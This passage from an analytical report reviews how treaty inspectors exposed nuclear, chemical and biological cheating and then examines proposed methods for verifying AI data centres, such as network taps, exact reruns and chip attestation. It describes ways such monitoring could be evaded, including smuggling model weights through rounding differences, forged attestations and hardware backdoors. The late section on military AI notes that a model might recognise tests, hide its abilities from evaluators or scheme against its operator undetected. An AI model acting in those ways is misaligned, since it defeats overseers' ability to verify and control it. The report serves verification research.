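In 1969, Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. It declared two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store at its Tuwaitha research centre, and IAEA inspectors visited them twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, says these facilities made up little more than a quarter of the site. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything useful for making nuclear weapons. Iraq first denied having any such material, but nine days later it listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim.

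Iraq's 1991 nuclear declaration left out a weapons development centre, several enrichment sites and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium. Iraq enriched uranium mainly with calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with huge magnets. The United States had used them in the Second World War and then abandoned them.

The first inspectors arrived in Iraq in May 1991 and found bombed, empty buildings. Someone had wrecked some of them further after the bombing and covered the traces with debris from elsewhere. At Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far larger than that work needed. American veterans of the Second World War calutron programme later studied the inspectors' photographs. Reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the inspectors had left.

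The discs were calutron magnets. A second team followed them to a military camp, but Iraq kept the inspectors out for three days and moved the equipment. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp. While the guards argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving from the back. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July.

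In September, an intelligence tip led inspectors to central Baghdad, where they found documents about bomb design. Iraqi officials held the team in a car park for days to get the documents back. After Hussein Kamel, a general who had overseen weapons programmes, left the country in August 1995, Iraq disclosed much more about its centrifuges and its bomb's explosive package, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' compilation of inspectors' reports.

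The routine inspectors had missed all this mainly because their job was to check declared material, which was still there. But Iraq also cheated at Tuwaitha, a site they visited, by secretly separating about five grams of plutonium from material irradiated in one of the inspected reactors. The system wasn't designed to catch such a small amount, about 1/1,600 of a significant quantity.

After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a more dangerous plan, a crash programme to make a bomb with highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel. The IAEA learned of the plan in talks in Baghdad in August 1995. By the IAEA's conversion times, turning such fuel into bomb components could have taken as little as one to three months, or less if the fuel was fresh. Inspections were six months apart, so Iraq might have finished before anyone noticed if the Gulf War had not stopped the work.

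Inspectors later destroyed more than 50,000 square metres of buildings in Iraq and removed all known weapon-usable material from the country. The failure of safeguards in Iraq also led governments to strengthen them elsewhere, including through the Additional Protocol.

### North Korea's missing plutonium

In May 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material. It declared a plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel and less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said came from a single operation in 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that North Korea's foreign minister promised the IAEA would "be able to see anything it likes".

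The inspectors' samples contradicted North Korea's report. In a briefing published by the IAEA (1993), Director General Hans Blix compared the declared plutonium and waste to two gloves that didn't match. The mismatch suggested that there was plutonium North Korea had not declared and waste the inspectors had not seen. The analyses also suggested that plutonium had been extracted in several operations.

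Such samples can show when plutonium was extracted because plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Extraction removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows how long ago the extraction took place. If several samples give different dates, the plant must have run more than once. But the samples couldn't show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

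Waste was the best remaining clue. Blix pointed out that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, while producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. A significant quantity, 8 kilograms, would therefore leave about 1,600 cubic metres.

In September 1992, North Korea showed IAEA officials one of the suspected nuclear waste stores, which it said was a one-storey building. The officials saw some military equipment but nothing nuclear, and they took no samples. Satellite pictures taken during construction later revealed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. The officials had failed to recognise the building because they didn't yet have the pictures. Other pictures showed North Korea covering a second waste site with earth and planting trees on it.

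North Korea refused a special inspection in February 1993 and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed the evidence of how long the fuel had been there. A deal with the United States that October froze the known plutonium programme. The deal also put off access to the waste stores for at least five years, according to Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*.

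The freeze collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In December 2002 North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) states that the agency was never able to verify the 1992 report. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors had caught the false declaration within months, but detection did not bring an adequate response, which is the kind of failure Iklé warned about.

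### Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which provided for no inspections and at first required no declarations. From 1987, members exchanged information each year about their high-security laboratories, and the Soviet Union took part without admitting that it had a weapons programme.

The Soviet Union had the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines.

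The first strong clue was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, while American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

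By then Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the wider programme. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992 and described work on a larger scale than Western governments had assumed.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Satellite pictures were little help in telling a weapons laboratory from a vaccine plant.

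American and British officials used Pasechnik's account to press for access, and in January 1991 their experts visited four institutes. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop. Russia agreed to further visits that year, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s before outsiders had seen the military laboratories. Nobody has verified that Russia dismantled the whole programme.

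### Syria's chemical declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It disclosed 41 chemical facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025). All the chemicals it declared left the country in 2014, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. The OPCW had certified only what Syria had declared, but its findings led some people to claim on social media that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

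How much Syria hid is still unknown. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), dated 24 May, counts 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have been involved in chemical weapons activities. The OPCW had identified 26 problems with Syria's declaration since 2014, and 19 were still open. They involved potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

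The inspectors had not been fooled. They had found gaps and inconsistencies for 12 years, but they depended on the government for answers.

The inspectors got more help after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. From March 2025 the new authorities helped OPCW teams visit more than 20 locations and interview former weapons experts. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. In early 2026 the government handed over 34 boxes of documents and another 7,500 pages. That May, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs, rockets and other munitions at several undeclared sites.

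Authorities that cooperate with inspectors can also lose evidence. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and in January 2026 the Syrian army was investigating their disappearance. The OPCW's staff also had to leave the country for several weeks that spring because of danger in the region.

Members of the convention suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. In November 2025 they authorised the Executive Council to decide when to restore those rights. According to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council on 4 June 2026 that Syria must declare the newly found weapons and destroy them under OPCW supervision, and that more sites needed inspection.

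### Iran's undeclared sites

Iran declares a civilian nuclear programme, and IAEA inspectors visited its facilities almost daily until June 2025. But in a 31 May 2025 report, the IAEA concluded that three undeclared sites had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, as quoted in Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). At one of them, Lavisan-Shian in Tehran, Iran used a uranium metal disc in 2003 to make neutron sources set off by explosives, according to Malaya's *Damning IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran*. Iran kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at a fourth site, Turquzabad, from 2009 to 2018.

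Documents and foreign intelligence helped inspectors learn where to look. Israeli agents stole a large archive of Iranian nuclear papers in early 2018, and that September Israel's prime minister publicly named Turquzabad. Inspectors went there in 2019 and to two of the other sites in 2020. The IAEA (2025) reported that they found man-made uranium particles at all three. They got no such evidence from Lavisan-Shian, where Iran had razed the buildings and removed soil by 2004.

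The inspectors had missed these activities for well over a decade because their regular visits were to declared facilities. Particles survived at three sites despite the delay, but the result at Lavisan-Shian shows that environmental samples are not infallible. Iran rejects the findings and claimed in its reply that its security services had found signs that sabotage caused the contamination.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined the attacks. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

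The IAEA has also lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's uranium. As of its November report, it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. If all the highly enriched uranium is at 60%, the maximum Iran had declared, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The monitoring gap had lasted 17 months, far longer than the IAEA's conversion times, although those are estimated for a state with working plants. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been running.

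In the three months before the report, Iran let inspectors into only one place, the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that on 19 November Britain, France, Germany and the United States accused Iran of "stonewalling". Earlier that month, Iran had argued that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of American attack. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. Whatever the legal merits of Iran's argument, a government that expects to be bombed has a reason to hide its uranium even if it isn't building a weapon, so inspectors can't infer much from its refusal of inspections alone.

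### How South Africa proved its account

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs while it was outside the NPT. It dismantled them before joining the treaty in July 1991, so building them did not break the treaty. That October it declared its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA, but did not mention the bombs. President F. W. de Klerk revealed them in March 1993.

The inspectors could weigh the enriched uranium in front of them, but their main problem was that South Africa might have kept some back. They used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much the plant should have produced. At first the figures did not match, and South African staff helped reconstruct the plant's history to explain the difference. The government also let inspectors visit places it had not declared, interview people who had worked on the bombs, and watch workers fill in the shafts it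 had drilled for a nuclear test.

The IAEA found no sign that the account was incomplete, but it could not rule out a small hidden stock, because production estimates have a margin of error. If a plant's records imply an output of 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235, give or take 5%, the true figure could be 50 kilograms higher or lower, which is two significant quantities. But to hide that much, a government would have had to forge years of consistent operating records and rely on its former weapons staff to tell the same story.

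South Africa wanted other countries to believe it had disarmed, and it had closed the plant that made its bomb material. Inspectors can't expect as much help from a state that still wants the weapons.

### Which evidence exposed the cheating?

The table lists what each kind of evidence revealed. A dash means that it played no large part that is publicly known.

| Case | Material measurements | Environmental samples | Defectors | Documents | Satellites and aerial pictures | Intelligence shared by states |
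|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | – | – | More detail from 1995 | Bomb design work | Buried magnets | Places to search |
| North Korea | Undeclared plutonium | – | – | – | Hidden waste stores | The satellite pictures |
| Soviet Union | – | – | Scale and purpose of the programme | – | – | Pasechnik's account |
| Syria | Chemical agents in buried barrels | – | – | Thousands of pages, after Assad fell | – | – |
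| Iran | – | Uranium particles at three sites | – | Archive stolen by Israel | Razed buildings at Lavisan-Shian | Tips about sites |
| South Africa | Check of uranium production | – | – | Plant operating records | Test site, spotted in 1977 | Soviet warning to the United States in 1977 |

The cases support the claim that large deceptions are discovered through several sources together. In Iraq, pictures led inspectors to the magnets, and a tip led them to documents that explained the programme's purpose. Iran's archive and foreign intelligence pointed to sites, and samples then confirmed that uranium had been there. Western governments learned enough from Pasechnik's account to demand access to Soviet institutes.

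Routine inspection did badly on its own. Baker notes that IAEA safeguards designed around declared nuclear sites repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. But in North Korea, inspectors did more than confirm what spies told them. Their own samples exposed the false declaration, and satellite pictures then suggested where to find the missing waste. In Syria too, inspectors recognised that the declaration was incomplete long before they could find what was missing.

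Checking one declared fact against another helped the inspectors even when it could not lead them to a hidden site. It also gave them specific questions to ask, which was useful because a state can dismiss a general accusation much more easily than a measurement that contradicts its own report.

### Cheating that nobody found or nobody tried

All these cases became known, so they may give a misleading picture of cheating in general. Suppose ten states run large secret programmes and ten run small ones, and others discover 80% of the large ones but only 10% of the small. The record will contain eight large programmes and one small one. Someone studying it would conclude that cheats nearly always need big plants and many employees, although half of them don't.

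Known cases also over-represent governments that lost wars or power. Investigators learned most about Iraq after its defeat, about the Soviet programme as the Soviet Union was collapsing, and about Syria after Assad fell. North Korea's government survived, and outsiders still don't know how much plutonium it had hidden by 1992. Intelligence agencies keep some of their sources secret, so published accounts may give defectors or inspectors too much credit for detecting the cheating.

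Cheating that inspections deterred is also missing from the known cases, because it never happened. If regular visits persuade every government not to steal material from declared plants, inspectors will never catch anyone doing it, and their visits will look useless. Some cheats may have built secret plants because inspectors watched the declared ones. If so, routine inspection made cheating slower and more expensive even though it didn't detect the secret plants.

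Iraq built most of its enrichment programme away from the facilities the IAEA inspected, which is some evidence that inspections deterred it from cheating at those facilities. But its crash programme to use safeguarded fuel suggests that inspections stopped deterring it once the government had risked a war. These cases do not show how many other governments considered cheating and decided against it.

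### Iraq in 2003

Past deception can also mislead the inspecting side. By 1997 the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of material for nuclear weapons, but it cautioned that this did not prove that nothing existed. It also thought it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and perhaps some components.

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain, which claimed that Iraq had active weapons programmes, invaded that month. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched for more than a year. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only some old munitions, and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

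Iraq's own actions had made the mistake more likely. It had secretly destroyed weapons and documents in 1991, so it could not later prove what had happened to the weapons. It also continued to obstruct inspectors, partly to protect Saddam Hussein.

The governments also gave too little weight to what inspectors did not find. Suppose a government thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq had an active nuclear programme, and an 80% chance that inspectors would find signs of one if it existed. Assuming inspectors never raised false alarms, finding no signs would lower the government's estimate to about 17%. But if the government thought Iraq was so good at hiding that inspectors had only a 10% chance of finding anything, the same result would lower its estimate only to about 47%.

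The inspectors of 2003 had far wider access than the routine inspectors who had missed almost everything by 1991, and they had years of documents, interviews and environmental measurements that their predecessors lacked. A nuclear programme also needs large equipment and leaves traces, so it is harder to hide than a few vials of a biological agent. Both facts weakened the case for the lower figure for the chance of detection, although a sceptical government could still defend it by pointing to the failure in 1991.

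## How could a declared AI data centre be inspected?

The United States and China have begun discussing AI risks, but they have not agreed on anything that inspectors could check. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue to exchange views and a channel to share reports of AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Neither includes inspections, and the channel will carry only what the reporting government chooses to send. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

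The next exchange was due in November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Neither government appears to have announced results from a separate session of the dialogue that month, but Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without giving details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

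Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, have drafted a much stricter agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training. Verification is central to the draft because the parties would not trust one another.

### A rule to test

Suppose two states agree to declare every training run that uses more than 10^25 operations, and one of them declares a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Shavit estimates that a run of that size would occupy 314 of these chips for a year. The whole data centre could finish it in little more than a day, and 1% of the chips could finish it in under four months. If inspectors accounted for 99% of the chips' working time over a year, the remaining 1% would be enough for three undeclared runs. If the threshold were ten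 times higher, that 1% would not be enough for even one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' task into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work produced the declared models and outputs, that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, that the declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centres, and that no other large collections of chips exist. The last part means looking for hidden data centres. For the test rule, inspectors at a declared data centre mainly need to know how large each declared training run was and what the chips did the rest of the time.

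### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. The test run would use about 2,000 chips for two months, which is near the lower end of that range. Three of the layers are technical and three rely on people. The table pairs each layer with an assumption that inspectors would otherwise have to take on trust.

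| Layer | What it does | Assumption it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | The operator describes each chip's work truthfully | Both sides must trust the chip's suppliers |
| Network taps | Separate devices record the data that chips exchange | The chips' own logs are honest | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
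| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how hard the chips worked, and inspectors check whether the declared work adds up to that amount | The declared work is all the work | Inspectors need an accurate estimate of how much power each kind of work uses |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a narrow, non-public channel | Nobody has fooled the equipment | Every accomplice may stay loyal |
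| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People who know of a violation will come forward | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | The inspectors know where to look and whom to ask | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think any one of these layers could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. But they say an inspected party could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology, so states could start using them much sooner.

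The paper calls the layers "largely independent", but some of them share weaknesses. Network taps and analog sensors would probably both need a separate group of trusted computers to analyse the results, so a state that corrupted those computers could defeat both layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on someone being willing to talk. The six layers may therefore give less protection than six independent checks would.

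The layers that rely on people can also be too slow. Pasechnik's account of the Soviet biological weapons programme was valuable even after many years because the programme was still running, but a training run could be over in two months, before anyone reported it.

### One request, from the customer to the auditor

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper MIRI published in June, gives a detailed design for the network-tap layer. Engineers should be able to add the system to existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya doubts that checking only total computing would stop a secret programme, so the system collects evidence about each piece of work.

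Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to translate a letter. The request enters the data centre through an optical fibre, a group of AI chips produces the translation, and the answer leaves through the same fibre. A network tap on the fibre reads all traffic in both directions, divides it into blocks, and computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each block. The tap can't interpret the letter or even detect where one request ends and the next begins.

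The inspector receives only the hashes, which make later changes to the record detectable. The operator keeps the original data and a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.

Some weeks later, the inspector picks blocks at random, and the translation is in one of them. The operator must supply the original data to an auditing room inside the data centre, whose only outside connections are a few tightly controlled links. Computers in the room check the data against the hashes, then rerun the translation with the model and settings that the operator declared. Cankaya recommends using at least three separate groups of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. If all the groups agree, the room releases a very short verdict to both sides, and the inspector never sees the letter or the model.

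Rerunning a large model takes powerful chips, which are too complicated for either side to check completely. Cankaya therefore divides the job between two machines. A small, simple computer that the inspector trusts sends the customer's request to an ordinary AI chip, but doesn't send the answer the operator claims to have produced. A corrupted chip that had this answer could just repeat it. Without it, the chip has to do the calculation, and the simple computer then compares the two answers.

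An operator who can't produce data that match the hash fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the model, or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the three groups of computers disagree, no verdict is released and both sides have to find out why.

Those investigations could become a heavy burden. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. At one million a day, even a 0.01% false-alarm rate would lead to 100 investigations a day, and inspectors might soon treat alarms as routine faults. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on an investigation procedure in advance but doesn't propose one. One reader of the online draft called this the least specific part of the design. The criticism is fair. The false-alarm rate depends on the equipment, so diplomats can't settle the problem alone.

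### Accounting for the rest of the day

A correct translation shows only what the chips did for a second or two. To find a hidden training run, inspectors also have to compare the recorded work with how much the chips could have done. Suppose a group of chips could have produced ten million answers in a day, but the records contain only six million. The chips may have been idle for part of the day because there were too few customers, or they may have been training an undeclared model.

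To make this comparison well, inspectors need to know how fast an honest operator would have run the same work. Baker and colleagues list estimating that speed as an unsolved problem. In the test case, a 5% error would be equivalent to 5,000 chips, enough to complete the undeclared run in about 23 days.

Inspectors could also look for a hidden model in the computers' memory. They would fill the spare memory with random data and demand random pieces of it back at short notice. A machine that returned the right data quickly would have no room left for anything else. Cankaya estimates that filling the fast memory of a group of several hundred chips would interrupt its work for tens of minutes, and that filling the built-in drives would take hours. Inspectors would also need to be sure that the data came from the machine being tested and not from a neighbouring one. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody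 has demonstrated this for separate servers over a data centre's network.

### Why the rerun has to be exact

Two AI chips can do the same calculation and get slightly different results, because computers round numbers as they go. A computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would still give 1,000. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. In a large model, such tiny differences can change a word in the answer.

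If inspectors tolerate small differences between the original answers and a rerun, a dishonest operator could use those differences to hide information in ordinary answers. In their paper on the tap, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, the operator of a very large, fully busy data centre could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. An exact rerun would prevent this because there would be no differences for inspectors to tolerate.

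To make exact reruns possible, the operator has to record details such as the chip type, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya reports doing this for Qwen3 4B, a small open model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has published software designed to make its much larger V4 model give identical results every time, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Training is harder to check. The same reader of Cankaya's draft eventually accepted that exact reruns could work for answering requests, but argued that training depends on too many parts that would all have to behave predictably. Each training step also builds on the ones before it, so inspectors can't easily pick one out and repeat it. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer customers, so inspectors would need to either tap the traffic entering and leaving the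 whole group or sample the very fast connections inside it.

Cankaya suggests verifying the handling of customer requests first and relying on audits of finished models until researchers can verify training. This order is sensible for the engineers, but it leaves a large gap in the test rule. An operator might prove that 90,000 chips spent the year answering customers and declare that the other 10,000 were doing a smaller, permitted training run. Those 10,000 chips could exceed the limit in less than 12 days. Unless inspectors can verify how much training those chips did, they have to rely on the operator's declaration for the activity that matters most. Shavit's proposal to save copies of a model from the chips' memory addresses training directly, but it requires inspectors to trust the software built into the chips.

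### A tap that neither side has to trust

Both sides have the same reasons to distrust a tap as to distrust a radiation detector beside a warhead. Cankaya and colleagues have designed the Secure Gateway Device to satisfy both sides without any processor that both have to trust.

The inspector computes the hashes on its own processor. The hashes leave through an optical splitter, a simple part made of glass fibres fused so that some of the light goes down each branch. One branch gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends. The operator independently hashes the same traffic and compares its hashes with the inspector's, so any extra information would show up as a mismatch.

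The inspector's processor might still send a message through the timing of its signals. To prevent this, the operator's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on at its own pace. A second splitter then gives the inspector a copy of what the equipment sent, so the inspector can confirm that the hashes were not changed. Both sides can examine the splitters under a microscope. This is much easier than examining a processor because splitters contain no electronics or software.

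The device also overwrites technical parts of the network traffic that could carry hidden messages, such as connection numbers. Some of the replacements must be random, and whichever side chose them could use them to send hidden messages. Each side therefore commits to a secret number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two. If at least one side chose its number at random, neither can control the result.

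These precautions are useless if data can leave by another route. Cankaya and colleagues assume that inspectors physically monitor the site and that the tapped fibres are its only outside connections. In Cankaya's overall design, inspectors continuously watch who enters, which machines they touch, the cables to the taps and the perimeter. Sensors monitor for suspicious radio signals and sounds. Inspectors also check a random sample of the simpler parts, such as the splitters.

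The arrangement resembles the gate monitoring at the Votkinsk missile factory, but a storage drive is much easier to hide than a missile. A data centre would therefore need much closer checks on people, and the host would have to accept foreign sensors and possibly foreign guards for as long as the agreement lasted.

Even a perfect tap wouldn't stop an operator from training a forbidden model and using it inside the building. The tap is meant to keep the results from leaving unnoticed. To discover the training run itself, inspectors would still need to account for how the chips' time was used.

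The device is still a specification, and the team has tested the idea only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A single connection at the edge of a data centre commonly carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Commercial systems already process traffic at speeds close to 100 gigabits per second, so this gap is less serious than it sounds. Stock exchanges use network taps to record trades, but those taps don't have to withstand a hostile government. The team calls for a working demonstration and for outside specialists to attack the device, and estimates that a first version would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

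### Chips that report on themselves

Inspectors would need less extra equipment if they could trust data from the chips themselves. In attestation, a chip uses a secret key stored inside it to sign a statement about what software it is running. The inspector then checks the signature, much as IAEA inspectors do with signed pictures from surveillance cameras. Some of the security features this requires are already common. Baker and colleagues think attestation could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other layer.

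Whoever makes a chip could build in a hardware backdoor, a secret change to its design or manufacture that lets someone get around its protections. A software update can't remove a flaw built into the silicon. A Chinese operator may suspect that American chips contain a backdoor, and American inspectors have the same reason to doubt a Chinese chip's evidence that its owner is complying. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which Ilhan and others concluded that no single method of checking a chip gives enough assurance against a very capable opponent.

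A chip that was sound when it was made can also be compromised later, if its owner extracts the secret key and uses it to forge attestations. A tamper-evident enclosure around the server can reveal attempts to extract the key, but it can't help if the chip was already compromised when it was sealed in. Attestation and enclosures therefore work best together, though inspectors must still trust the chip's maker.

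Routine repairs would make enclosures difficult to manage. Cankaya and colleagues use data from a large training run by Meta to estimate that one unexpected hardware failure occurs for every 50,000 hours of chip time. A data centre with 100,000 chips would then have about 48 failures a day. If a quarter of them required someone to open an enclosure, inspectors would face 12 legitimate openings a day, any of which could be used to hide tampering.

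Cankaya recommends that researchers work on comparing the results of chips that each side trusts separately, instead of trying to build advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. This seems the better choice for an agreement in the next few years because it avoids replacing the chips already in use. However, it depends much more on guards, cameras and control of the building.

### What builders have tested

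Published tests cover individual parts of these systems. Cankaya's overview describes no trial of a complete system in a working data centre, and Baker and colleagues say the field still needs pilot programmes.

Some tests have examined software that could help inspectors interpret the evidence. Cankaya describes an AI inspector, built by Hausenloy and Li, that reads measurements such as power use, temperature and memory use. In a demonstration, it judged whether chips were training a model or running one, and how large the model was. A demonstration like this doesn't show how well the software would work if an operator were trying to mislead it.

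Other researchers have tested zero-knowledge proofs, the cryptographic idea behind the neutron comparison of warheads. These proofs could make the auditing room unnecessary. One system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion weights over about 2,000 word fragments, a rate of about 108 proofs a day.

Proofs are slow, but inspectors need them for only a sample of requests. In a fleet of 200,000 chips handling 17 billion requests a day, Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could prove about 11,000 requests. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests were false. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would need about 1,000 chips, if the computation required keeps growing as it did in the tests. These figures cover only declared requests, so they provide no assurance about chip time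 missing from the records. Existing proofs also use simplified arithmetic that doesn't reproduce the chips' rounding exactly.

Amodo Design, which develops verification hardware, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification technologies can let the US and China slow AI development without naively trusting each other. The company has an interest in the technology, and the evidence for its claim is thin so far. Cankaya describes Amodo's experiments on wiping computer memory as early work still in progress.

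*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include scholars from the US and China, is more cautious. It describes the available methods as varying in maturity and calls for more research and testing with governments and industry. A first trial could be small. Cankaya and colleagues say that one AI server, one tap and one server for checking the results would represent the main features of a much larger system.

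### Rules about military AI

The understanding that Bessent described in Shenzhen is a different kind of rule, which would require a human to be involved before AI launched any major military operation. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to decide which operations are major or how much human involvement is enough.

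Such a rule would be hard to verify even with better definitions. Inspectors can measure a missile and detect the neutrons its warheads emit, but a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, because the difference is in the software. Even if inspectors could examine the software, its owner could replace it after they left. A model may also behave differently in a test than in a war, either because someone designed it to recognise tests, as Volkswagen did with its cars, or because training produced that behaviour unintentionally.

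The data-centre methods answer part of this objection. If an approved model runs in a tapped data centre, the operator can't replace it undetected after an inspection, because random reruns would give different answers from those on record. But this doesn't work for a copy of the model on a submarine or in a drone, where inspectors have no tap and can't return whenever they like.

Reruns also can't show that a model will behave well. They confirm that the model in use is the one evaluators tested, but if that model concealed something during the test, it will pass every later check. Another reader of Cankaya's draft similarly pointed out that if a model schemed against its operator, the records of its work would still be accurate, and the taps and hashes would reveal nothing wrong.

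The table shows what this means for different rules, assuming that the technical problems with taps and reruns can be solved.

| Rule | Could inspectors check it at a declared data centre? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No undeclared training run above a compute limit | Yes, if they can verify training | The run needs many chips for a long time |
| Only approved models may run | Yes | A different model gives different answers when rerun |
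| Nobody may use an approved model for certain purposes, such as fraud | Partly | Someone has to judge the content, which will cause false alarms |
| A model must pass a safety test before use | Partly | Inspectors can confirm which model took the test, but it may have hidden its abilities |
| AI may not launch a major military operation without a human | No | The decision happens elsewhere, in software that its owner can change |

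Negotiators who want to restrict military AI could therefore limit things that inspectors can count or measure, such as the amount of computing used to train military models, or the number of armed drones of a certain type each side has, whatever software the drones use. These limits wouldn't guarantee that a human makes the final decision, but a violation would leave evidence that an inspector could find.

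Rules about computing are effective only if they apply to military data centres as well as commercial ones. Governments will want to exempt their most secret sites, but a state could then do a forbidden training run at an exempt site without having to hide the building.

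## Could a hidden AI data centre be found?

A state could open every declared data centre to inspectors, including military ones, and still train a forbidden model on chips in an undeclared building. Inspectors could account for every second of chip time at the declared sites and find nothing wrong.

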